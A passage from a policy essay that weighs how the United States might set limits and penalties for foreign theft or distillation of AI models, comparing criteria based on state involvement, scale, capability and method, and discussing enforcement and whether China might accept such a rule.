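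State involvement is a poor limit because outsiders can rarely establish it, as the Linwei Ding case showed. It would also let the private security firm keep the cyberattack model, at least until someone showed that the firm had passed it to a ministry. Evidence of state involvement is more useful for deciding how severe a response should be.

Scale is a useful measure only for distillation, and even there outsiders have to trust the developer's count of the answers taken from its model. A large number of answers may also matter less than a few good ones, as the Stasi's files suggest. The number of files does not matter for stolen weights, because one file is enough.

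A limit based on capability comes closest to what people fear. It would be hard to apply to the taker's resulting model, since an intelligence service will not hand over a secret model for testing, and a test cannot show where a skill came from. The government could instead apply the limit to the source model. American developers already keep some models, such as Mythos, off general sale because of their hacking skills. Everyone can see which models are on general sale, so a Chinese company would know in advance which ones were off limits. The coding model in the example would be below the limit if the developer sold it to the public with its full abilities.

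Developers would then have an incentive to call a valuable model dangerous in order to get government protection for it. Government testers, such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to confirm the danger independently and before any theft, or the limit would look like an excuse for punishing a successful competitor.

The most workable rule would probably base the response on both the capability taken and the method used. The United States would use its strongest penalties against anyone who took a restricted, dangerous model or distilled its withheld abilities, whatever the method. It would still prosecute ordinary hacking and insider theft, but would not impose sanctions or start a diplomatic dispute over something like the translation model. It would leave most distillation of publicly sold abilities to the developers' own defences and lawsuits, and treat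 the use of stolen payment cards and access keys as ordinary crime. In the coding case, Anthropic or OpenAI could close the accounts and sue the company, but the United States would not impose blocking sanctions on it.

Enforcement would still be difficult. The Center for Data Innovation warns that Chinese developers with state backing may accept sanctions and carry on. A company that expects to be listed for military links anyway would also have little reason to stay within the limit. If the limit were public, distillers would know how much they could take without being punished, but companies cannot adjust their behaviour to a secret one.

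China might accept part of such a rule. Its government has no obvious interest in criminals obtaining a model that could attack Chinese banks, and it could demand the same protection for dangerous models that Chinese developers keep private. It would be much less likely to accept a rule that American officials could extend to any model they considered commercially important.
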